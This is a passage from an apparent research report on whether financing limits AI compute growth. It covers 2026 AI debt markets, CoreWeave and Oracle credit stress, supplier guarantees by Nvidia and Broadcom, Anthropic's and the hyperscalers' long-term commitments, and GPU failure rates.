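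If hyperscalers could raise no outside money, their capex could still grow about 23% a year along with their cash flow, as long as they stopped paying dividends and buying back shares. That is within the 20% to 40% annual growth in chip spending needed to reach the forecast of 600 million H100e by 2030. Reaching the extended trend of 2 billion H100e would take 68% growth, far more than their cash flow could support. Cash flow would probably also grow more slowly than 23%, because some of it comes from AI developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

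### Credit in autumn 2026

Worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. These figures come from a Morgan Stanley report summarized in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. AI companies sold no investment-grade bonds in the US market that September.

Morgan Stanley called this a pause and did not think lenders had run out of money. The big companies had already borrowed heavily in the first half of the year, data centers were meeting political resistance, and a jump in interest rates was forcing developers to renegotiate projects. Amazon still sold £4.25 billion of bonds that month, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank sold about $10 billion of junk bonds.

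Oracle's lenders had more trouble. Banks that had lent about $18 billion for its New Mexico data center tried to sell the loan to investors, but in September its market price was only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026). Investors worried about construction delays, the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debt. In July, S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

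On October 14, high US inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.3%. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares lost about 15.5% and the price of its bonds fell for a second day, which raised their yield above 15%. The bonds had yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave sold them, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). CoreWeave doesn't pay the higher yield on bonds it has already sold, but it would have to offer a similar yield to sell new ones of the same kind.

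The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt also rose. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In October, five years of cover cost about 11% to 12% of the insured debt per year (Mark, 2026, *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent*). By late November it cost a record 13.14%. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies a default risk of about 22% per year (13.14% / 0.6) and about 67% over five years, close to S&P's own figure of 68%. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge for the chance that they have misjudged it.

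Other weak borrowers felt the same pressure. 鲍 reported in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave* that, in the week of October 12, banks selling a $5 billion loan for the neocloud startup Volta had to offer investors a yield of more than 11%. Grant Nachman of the investment firm Shorecliff thought that large unsecured loans to neoclouds, which give the lender no claim on particular assets, had become prohibitively expensive or impossible to get. His assessment did not cover secured loans.

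In November, AI companies borrowed heavily even as the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds rose to 18%. They raised $80 billion of debt that month through November 29, more than in any month except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the total for the year to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. Since Morgan Stanley counted $466 billion through September, these figures imply roughly $50 billion for October.

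On November 25, the day of that record yield, banks were reported to be preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion for CoreWeave at 7% to 7.5%. Neither the banks nor CoreWeave had confirmed the terms. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) explains why the two rates can differ so much. The loan would pay for chips that Meta has agreed to rent, and the lenders could take the chips if CoreWeave defaulted. Holders of the 18% bond have no such claim, and no customer contract backs their debt.

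A neocloud with a customer like Meta can still make most of its chip purchases on these terms. Suppose it borrows 80% of the price at 7.25% and the rest at 18%. The average rate is 9.4%, and the yearly payment on $1 billion of chips is $260 million, only about 6.5% more than if it had borrowed the full amount at 7%. A neocloud that wants to buy chips before it has customers would have to pay something like 18%, if it could borrow at all.

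### The fall in AI shares

China's AI shares fell first. By late October, the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had lost about 40% from its midyear peak, erasing roughly $480 billion, according to Sterling. In the same weeks, four of the largest US technology companies said they would spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about as much as Wall Street had expected in July. The two groups have different shareholders and mostly different customers, so US spending plans are weak evidence about what Chinese companies will do.

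US technology shares lost about $3 trillion in early November, and people disagree about why. Democrats had won the midterm elections on November 3, and some investors expected strict regulation of AI. MacCarthy and Klaus think doubts about AI's returns mattered more, since AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote and Gartner had published its figure for the revenue gap in October. Fear of regulation could reduce chip orders by making data centers harder to build, while doubts about returns could do so by making data centers harder to finance.

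Nvidia alone lost nearly $2 trillion in market value, or more than 30%, between its record on October 6 and mid-November, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). Part of that fall came from Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive on November 12 over his personal conduct, not from weaker demand for chips. The board reinstated him eleven days later. Nvidia sells chips rather than buying them, so its share price has no direct effect on how many its customers order.

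### What happened to orders

The turmoil had little visible effect on total chip purchases through early December. The four US companies kept their spending plans for 2026. Morgan Stanley expected the six largest spenders, which by its count include Oracle and SpaceX, to invest about $1.4 trillion in 2027, well above the $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion that most analysts were predicting. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. CoreWeave's capex rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third.

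All of these numbers lag behind investors' mood. CoreWeave's third quarter ended two weeks before its bonds collapsed, and Nvidia was mostly delivering chips ordered earlier. If lenders' caution in October reduced orders, the effect would appear in 2027 deliveries. Most of the companies will present their 2027 spending plans early that year, and those plans will be a better test.

The strain was easier to see in individual projects. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, collected several cases from the Financial Times and The New York Times:

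- SB Energy, a data-center developer that SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to earn the $430 billion it has under contract, mostly from OpenAI. It postponed its stock-market listing.
- The neocloud Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned data centers.
- Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, out of almost 500,000 planned.

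Such companies could cancel large plans without any chipmaker losing a sale in 2026. SB Energy had not finished any data centers by October, so most of the chips for its sites would have arrived in later years.

Some investors regard the episode as another false alarm. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, quotes Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, who pointed out that AI shares had recovered from every earlier scare and gone on to new records, and that results from the chipmaker TSMC still showed strong demand. But he did not think companies across the industry could keep financing themselves indefinitely if interest rates kept rising.

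### Who can keep buying

The table ranks buyers roughly from least to most dependent on private investors.

| Buyer | Main sources of money | What could stop its purchases |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed buyers | Government budgets and state funds | A change of policy, lower state income or export controls |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon | Profits from other businesses, then bonds and new shares | Weak returns, or shareholders who demand cuts |
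| Oracle | Debt, since its capex exceeds its cash flow | A junk rating, or banks that cannot resell its loans |
| AI developers | Customers, new shares and borrowing by partners | A closed market for new shares |
| Neoclouds | Debt secured by chips and customer contracts | Loss of a major customer, or a refusal to lend |

The four strongest hyperscalers would be best able to keep buying chips in a credit squeeze. Morgan Stanley puts the group's typical credit rating at AA- and its cash at 132% of its debt. It considers them largely insensitive to interest rates, because they expect chips to earn more than the debt costs. This holds only while expected returns stay high. A company with plenty of cash can still decide to stop buying, so the group's financial strength protects the compute stock much better against a credit squeeze than against a revenue shortfall.

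CoreWeave, by contrast, spent about four times its revenue on capex in the third quarter, so it could not have paid for most of its chips without lenders. It also rents buildings for 15 years or more, but its customers sign shorter contracts, so it would still owe rent if they left.

AI developers rent most of their compute, so a developer that runs short of money reduces chip orders indirectly. It signs fewer rental contracts, which leaves neoclouds with fewer contracts to show lenders when they want to borrow to buy chips. Investment in AI companies fell from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103 billion in the third, according to figures that Minevich cites. A few very large deals can swing such totals, so the fall may be a poor measure of how much money developers could raise if they needed it.

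State-backed buyers could keep buying chips through a credit squeeze, but they would struggle to make up for cuts by the hyperscalers. If hyperscalers made 71% of purchases, in line with their share of the stock, and cut them by a fifth, total purchases would fall by 14%. State-backed buyers with a 10% share of purchases would have to more than double their orders to offset that.

While AI chips are scarce, a chipmaker that loses an order from a neocloud can usually sell the chips to someone else, so the world's stock grows by the same amount. Sterling reports that the International Energy Agency expects the high-bandwidth memory these chips need to stay in short supply through at least the end of 2027. Once there is no longer a queue for chips, every canceled order reduces additions to the stock.

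### Supplier financing

Chip suppliers can also help their customers pay by investing in them, lending to them, promising to rent their unsold capacity, or guaranteeing their debts. People call such arrangements circular when the money comes back to the supplier as chip sales.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a large deal of this kind for Anthropic. Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments gradually repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom also covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

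Investors charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On the $1 billion purchase above, the lower rate would reduce the yearly payment by about 7%. The guarantee probably accounts for only part of that saving, since holders of the 8.5% debt are also repaid last. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI developers' compute. The planned loan based on Meta's contract suggests that this was still true in November for projects backed by a strong company.

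Nvidia has gone further than Broadcom. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-center campus for OpenAI and agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032, according to Minevich. In August 2026 it also signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to create financing platforms for AI data centers. The partners hope to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, and Nvidia can choose to guarantee up to $125 billion of that.

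Supporters can argue that supplier guarantees steady chip purchases. A frightened lender may refuse a sound project because it can't judge what used chips will be worth, and a supplier that knows the market is better placed to take that risk. Nvidia can also afford large guarantees. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, so the full Ohio guarantee equals less than two quarters of profit, and payments under it would presumably be spread over years.

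Nvidia's profits come from the same boom, though. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as it had to start paying on its guarantees, leaving it less able to support new purchases. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave a similar warning on October 13 in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of its latest *Global Financial Stability Report*. The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023, in which companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If an important customer got into trouble, forecasts of that revenue would fall, and so would the value of the debt that depends on it.

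If customers paid only half of what they had promised, their payments would total $700 billion, only slightly more than the $650 billion of debt, before counting interest and the cost of running the data centers.

Supplier financing could also make a later cut in orders larger, because it lets buyers order more than customers need. Suppose customers need 100 units of new capacity a year, and easy credit lets data-center owners order 140 a year for two years. By the third year they have 80 units too many, so they order only 20, an 86% drop even though customers' needs never changed. Over the three years the owners have bought 300 units, the same as if they had ordered 100 every year. A large fall in orders therefore doesn't necessarily make the 2030 stock smaller, though it could if the losses scare lenders away from financing the next round.

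SiliconANGLE roughly estimates that if Nvidia's platforms raise the money they are seeking, the chance of a broad crash falls from 10% to 5% in 2027 and from 25% to 20% in 2028, but rises from 20% to 30% in 2030. These are one analyst team's judgments, but a shift towards a later crash is plausible because more credit would let companies keep building for longer, and more capacity would have to find customers later. A crash in 2030 would also affect that year's stock less than a crash in 2027 would, because most of the chips would already have been delivered.

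### Local opposition

Many communities are blocking data centers for reasons unrelated to credit, such as electricity prices. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Developers, local governments or regulators had delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large US projects by October, according to a count by the data firm RegLayer that Parekh cites. In the statistics, such cancellations look like a downturn even when the developer has customers and money.

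Opposition and credit affect each other. A lender charges more for a project that may never get a permit, and a developer who pays interest during a long delay needs a higher rent afterwards. But lower interest rates won't help a project that can't get a permit, and the chips meant for it can often go to another site.

When sites are late, companies may keep taking delivery of chips. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia systems before their data centers were ready, with about $3 billion more each month, according to internal emails from August that Sterling cites. Amazon says keeping equipment near its sites is routine. These chips count toward the stock before they are in use, so local opposition reduces the compute in use before it reduces the stock. If storage filled up, Amazon would eventually have to order less.

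The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky argues that the opposition could protect AI companies by preventing some of their overbuilding. If so, owners would add less compute in the next few years, but they would have fewer unused chips to put to use before ordering more.

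## Committed spending: how much of the future stock long-term contracts secure

In a downturn, companies can only cut AI purchases they are still free to cancel. By late 2026, hyperscalers, AI developers and chipmakers had signed contracts worth trillions of dollars, some running into the 2040s. These contracts protect the compute stock before 2030 from a credit squeeze or revenue shortfall less than their total value suggests. Much of the money is for buildings and electricity, the same money often appears in several companies' accounts, and some of the largest contracts let the customer leave if the seller fails to deliver.

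### Degrees of commitment

"Committed" can describe anything from a chip already running to a figure in a press release. The table lists commitments from firmest to weakest.

| Stage | Cost of backing out | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | The price already paid, minus resale value | The owner and its lenders |
| Chips delivered and awaiting power | The same, plus storage | The owner and its lenders |
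| Non-cancellable chip orders | Up to the full price, or a negotiated fee | The buyer, or the chipmaker if the buyer can't pay |
| Buildings under construction | Money spent so far, and often years of rent | The developer, its lenders or the tenant |
| Take-or-pay customer contracts | The remaining minimum payments | The customer, or the cloud company if the customer can't pay |
| Options and announcements | Nothing, or a deposit | Hardly anyone |

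Chips in the first two rows already count toward the stock. A non-cancellable order will almost certainly add to it, because a buyer who has to pay for the chips anyway might as well take them.

A company that has started constructing a building for chips is more likely to buy them, though it isn't obliged to. Suppose it plans a $2 billion building for $6 billion of chips. The project is worth starting only if the company expects income worth at least $8 billion. Once it has paid for the building, the chips are worth buying if they will bring in more than $6 billion, so expected income can fall from $8 billion by almost a quarter before the company leaves the building empty. If it has only dug the foundations, a much smaller drop would stop the project.

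Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. If it spent only $80 billion, it would owe Google the remaining $41.3 billion. Such a contract gives the cloud company a reason to buy chips and helps it borrow the money to do so, but the company still has to order them.

Announcements commit companies to very little. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centers. The companies never signed a binding contract on those terms, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

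### The hyperscalers' $3 trillion

The largest reported total is Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In late October 2026 it was $3.2 trillion, including $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. In July, Bloomberg had counted almost $2.4 trillion for the same companies excluding Oracle, with $902 billion for Alphabet, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

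Data-center leases secure space for chips rather than the chips themselves, and companies pay for them over many years. Meta's spending commitments totaled more than $800 billion, just under half of it for data-center leases that had not yet begun and run for up to 30 years, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). If Meta paid $390 billion for those leases in equal annual amounts over 30 years, only $52 billion would fall due in the first four.

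The $1.9 trillion of other purchases includes chips, along with construction, energy and some things unrelated to AI, such as consumer devices at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. Bloomberg gave no separate figure for chips, and its Microsoft numbers for purchases and construction were four months old. The count leaves out debt and leases already in force, so it understates the total the companies owe.

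Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that the five largest hyperscalers were expected to spend $1.3 trillion on capex in 2027. Even if all $1.9 trillion were for capex, it would cover only about 18 months of spending at that rate.

### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic's published commitments grew from $518 billion to $901 billion within six weeks, partly because the later figures covered more kinds of contract. The lower figure, from a September Reuters article carried by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, covered six partners over a decade. About 80% of that amount was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic's November 2 filing listed $895.4 billion, and an amendment eight days later raised this to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

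About half of Anthropic's committed spending falls after 2030, too late to add to the 2030 compute stock. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Of the $451.6 billion, $70.7 billion falls in the 12 months after September 2026, so the remainder averages about $117 billion a year through 2030.

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, listed the minimum payments to the three largest cloud companies:

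| Cloud company | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

These payments cover chips, buildings, electricity and the cloud companies' profit, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to chips. Anthropic's leases on equipment from Broadcom, which came to $161.2 billion in the September version, are much closer to pure chip spending and are largely non-cancellable.

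According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was in contracts that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing, a site and regulatory approval. These less firm contracts made up only 6% of the payments due in the first 12 months ($4.3 billion of $69.8 billion), but 25% of later payments.

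A contract's headline value can be much larger than the spending it firmly commits. Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion through 2029 under its contracts with Elon Musk's xAI, but it can cancel most of them with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that one of these contracts, which SpaceX lists in its prospectus, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. With 90 days' notice, only about $3.75 billion of that is firm at any time.

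### Cloud companies' backlog

A backlog is the value of signed customer contracts whose revenue a company has not yet earned. Nvidia put the cloud industry's combined backlog at more than $2 trillion in August 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum payments equaled about 19% of that.

Backlog figures for other companies are older and have probably changed a good deal since. Microsoft reported $625 billion at the end of 2025, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Oracle reported $553 billion at the end of February 2026, and CoreWeave had $66.8 billion at the end of 2025.

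A backlog is the amount customers have promised to pay for computing and other cloud services, in some cases over ten years. It includes no chip orders, and some of the revenue will come from chips that are already running, so a $500 billion backlog doesn't imply $500 billion of new hardware.

### Nvidia's orders for parts

Nvidia has made large commitments of its own to make sure it can build enough chips. Its supply commitments were $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They rose to $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July, according to its quarterly filing. By October they had reached $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

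The $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of production at the current pace. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the products it sold cost about $29 billion to make. If those costs grew 50% a year, the commitments would last about two years, until late 2028.

However, most of the $279 billion in July was for long-term memory supplies from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*). Nvidia may therefore have secured memory for much longer than other parts.

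These commitments bind Nvidia rather than its customers. Nvidia warns in the same filing that customers may postpone purchases if they lack data centers or capital. Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices. Each $100 of system sales costs Nvidia about $25, so Nvidia could halve its prices and still make a profit. A customer whose budget had also halved could then buy as many chips as before. Supply commitments therefore protect the number of chips delivered more than the amount spent on them, as long as buyers have data center space for the chips.

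### One dollar, counted several times

Suppose an AI developer promises a cloud company $1 for computing. To provide the computing, the cloud company promises 15 cents to a landlord, 10 cents to an electricity supplier and 50 cents to a chipmaker. The remaining 25 cents are for staff, interest and profit. The chipmaker then promises 13 of its 50 cents to companies that make memory and other parts. These shares are invented, apart from the chipmaker's costs, which are based on Nvidia's margin.

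| Company | Expects to receive | Has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | – | $1.00 |
| Cloud company | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Landlord | $0.15 | – |
| Electricity supplier | $0.10 | – |
| Chipmaker | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| Parts suppliers | $0.13 | – |
| Total | $1.88 | $1.88 |

The developer will pay only $1, of which 50 cents will buy chips, but adding up every company's contracts would give $3.76.

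The published totals overlap in the same way. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is part of Anthropic's $901 billion total and presumably also of AWS's backlog. Amazon signs leases and orders equipment to serve customers like Anthropic, and those leases and orders appear in Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion total. AWS is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, and some of Nvidia's $390 billion will pay for the memory in them. Because of this overlap, the sum of the four headline totals, about $6.5 trillion, has no useful meaning.

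Supplier financing can also create both a lease and a loan on the same chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes pay Anthropic's chip rent, and that Anthropic's 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. At that rate, $1 of rent deferred for five years becomes a debt of $1.54. The separate TPU lease deal led by Apollo was meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's own balance sheet, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

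### Whether contracts guarantee the buildout

The buildout is closest to guaranteed for the next year or so. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it owes under its contracts in the following 12 months. The hyperscalers can also pay for what they have ordered. A company that has to pay for computing anyway will probably use it, so chips are less likely to sit idle.

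But the people and businesses who use AI have committed to very little future spending. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, just over 1% of what Anthropic has since committed to pay. The company is trying to move more customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

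A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic could keep paying if its revenue stopped growing:

1. Revenue stays at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year. Costs other than computing stay at about $31 billion.
2. In the first 12 months, Anthropic pays $71 billion for its commitments, so its cash falls by about $34 billion, to $98 billion.
3. After that, commitments average $117 billion a year, and it loses about $80 billion a year.
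4. The cash runs out around the end of 2028.

Selling $60 billion of shares would make Anthropic's money last about nine months longer. This estimate treats all costs as cash, although some are not, and assumes that Anthropic can't drop any contracts or put off more rent, so the money could last longer than estimated. It would run out sooner if revenue fell.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing purchases around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. That should let it meet its purchase commitments in most cases where growth disappoints. But if revenue stopped growing, the result would probably be worse than that forecast, and Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts several months after he said this.

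#### A few customers

Many of the cloud industry's contracts depend on the same two developers. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose almost half of the backlog it reported at the end of 2025, and Oracle and CoreWeave would each lose a large customer. Chip sales are also concentrated. Three direct customers provided 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year, though some of them may be manufacturers that assemble servers for other companies, so the figure doesn't reliably show who ends up with the chips.

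The large cloud companies could absorb the loss of a big customer more easily than a neocloud. They could use the chips themselves or rent them to someone else.

#### Late deliveries

A take-or-pay contract protects a cloud company only if the company delivers the capacity. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract for which Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

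A credit squeeze can therefore cause a contract to fail even when the customer still has plenty of money. If a neocloud can't borrow to buy chips, it can't deliver the promised capacity, and the customer may have the right to cancel. Anthropic warns that higher financing costs could lead suppliers to delay, reduce or never deliver the capacity Anthropic has contracted.

Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus has a similar gap. It covers parts of OpenAI's rent and electricity payments under 20-year leases, which makes it easier for the developer to borrow for the buildings, but it doesn't pay for the chips inside them. The guarantee for each building generally takes effect only when that building's lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first of nine data centers to enter service in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028.

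Nvidia protects some neoclouds more directly. By July, it had promised to rent up to $36 billion of their capacity, typically over six years, and they can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more. This secures some demand for chips that they would otherwise be afraid to buy.

#### Renegotiation

Even when a contract is clear, a cloud company may be better off accepting less than it is owed. Suppose a customer owes $10 billion a year for another five years but can afford only $7 billion, and the market rent for the same capacity has fallen to $6 billion. Accepting $7 billion is better for both, because insisting on $10 billion may bankrupt the customer and force the cloud company to rent out the capacity for $6 billion.

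Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a further reason to be lenient with Anthropic, because they have invested in it and sell its models. A developer in financial trouble would probably ask them to spread payments over more years. If they agreed, they would have less reason to buy chips in 2029 or 2030, even if they eventually received all their money.

Chipmakers can also renegotiate. A hyperscaler that buys chips every year might ask to delay half its order by a year, and Nvidia would be reluctant to sue one of its largest customers. A delay from 2028 to 2029 wouldn't change the stock at the end of 2030 unless the customer also reduced its later orders.

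#### Bankruptcy

Under US law, a bankrupt company can usually reject contracts that neither side has finished carrying out. The supplier can claim damages, but as an unsecured creditor it may receive only part of what it is owed.

The law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent, generally at one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, and never at more than three years' rent. If a neocloud goes bankrupt with 20 years left on a lease at $100 million a year, the landlord can claim at most $300 million of the $2 billion in future rent. A hyperscaler is unlikely to go bankrupt, so its 20-year lease is worth far more than the same lease with a startup.

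If a neocloud went bankrupt, its installed chips would stay in the stock, but chips it had planned to add and not yet paid for might never be installed.

### Deals that changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have already cut, delayed or passed on several large AI computing deals, so far with little visible effect on total chip purchases.

In March 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity in the US and Europe over six months. They said that Google had taken over some of the capacity outside the US and Meta some of it in the US. In the same month, Semafor reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy almost $12 billion of additional computing from CoreWeave and that OpenAI had taken it instead.

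CoreWeave had to renegotiate a delivery schedule in autumn 2025 because a developer was late in finishing a data center. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year, but the customer accepted later delivery without canceling any chips, and the contract kept its full value.

In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand their large data center in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Crusoe, the site's developer, then signed Microsoft as a tenant.

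OpenAI also lowered its overall plans. In late 2025, Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The cut was smaller than it looks because the two figures cover different periods, but it suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was never firm.

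In the Microsoft, CoreWeave and Abilene cases, someone else wanted the capacity or the customer was willing to wait. These deals changed during a shortage, when a developer that lost one tenant could quickly find another. In a downturn, several large buyers would probably try to back out at once, and few companies would want more capacity. The cases show that companies can get out of plans and options cheaply, but are weak evidence that developers could find new buyers for canceled capacity in 2028.

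### How firmly each year's additions are fixed

The table estimates what share of the additions companies were planning in late 2026 would still arrive if nobody signed new contracts after December 2026 and buyers cut whatever they could without paying heavy penalties. The percentages are this report's inference, and no company publishes the figures needed to calculate them exactly.

| Year | Share of planned additions already fixed |
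|---|---|
| 2027 | 75–90% |
| 2028 | 35–55% |
| 2029 | 10–25% |
| 2030 | 5–10% |

Hyperscalers have probably ordered most of their chips for 2027, and much of the space for them is finished or under construction. Their $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments would cover all of the $1.3 trillion in capex expected that year if the commitments were entirely for capex and fell due as early as possible. Some are for other things or fall due later, so less than 100% of that capex is fixed. Neoclouds without strong customers are the most likely to fall short of their plans.

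At most $600 billion of purchase commitments would remain after 2027. If capex grew another 30% in 2028, to about $1.7 trillion, these commitments would cover roughly 35% of it, and probably less. Two factors raise the estimate. Companies will have partly built many of the data centers meant for 2028, which gives them more reason to buy chips for them. Nvidia has also secured a large supply of memory, which it would rather sell in cheap chips than leave unused.

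By 2029, contracts secure buildings and payments much more than chips. Companies can buy chips much faster than they can build a very large data center, so they can wait until 2028 to decide how many chips to put in a building they are starting now. Take-or-pay contracts give cloud companies a reason to fill these buildings, but only to the extent that their customers can pay. By the calculation above, Anthropic would run out of cash just before the start of 2029.

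Firm orders probably cover hardly any of the chips for 2030. Google and Anthropic plan more TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, worth an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, but Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations. A few other long-term contracts and state-backed projects would probably go ahead in a downturn.

The fixed shares will rise as companies place new orders. If they keep ordering at the current pace, the fixed share for 2028 could reach 75% to 90% by the end of 2027. A downturn that began in early 2028 would then mainly affect 2029 and 2030, the years with the largest planned additions.

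## Service life and idle hardware: what happens to chips already installed

If a downturn began in early 2028, data centers would already hold about 100 million H100e or more. Cutting orders would not remove these chips, so the 2030 stock also depends on how long owners keep them in service. Estimates of a chip's life range from one to ten years, partly because people define "life" differently.

| Lifetime | It ends when | Evidence in late 2026 |
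|---|---|---|
| Physical | The chip breaks and nobody repairs it | Most chips last at least six years |
| Accounting | The owner has written off the full cost | Five or six years at most large owners |
| Economic | The chip earns less than it costs to run | The A100, from 2020, has not reached this point |
| Replacement | A newer chip would earn more from the same power connection | About three years in some data centers, longer in a shortage |

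Only physical failure is certain to remove a chip from the stock. A chip replaced by a newer one can move to another site. Epoch AI tracks a chip's "frontier lifespan", the time from its release to the last top-ten AI model trained on it, but the chip can still serve customers for years after that.

### How often chips break

*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) traces the most quoted failure rate, 9% a year, to Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 model. If every failure destroyed a chip, half of the chips bought in a given year would still work after about seven years.

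Actual losses are probably smaller, because the rate comes from counting GPU faults that interrupted a 54-day training run, and many such faults leave the chip usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, reports that engineers at ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73% of failures. Other faults need a reset or a repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many required the vendor's help. Such failures make a cluster expensive to maintain, but repaired chips stay in the stock.

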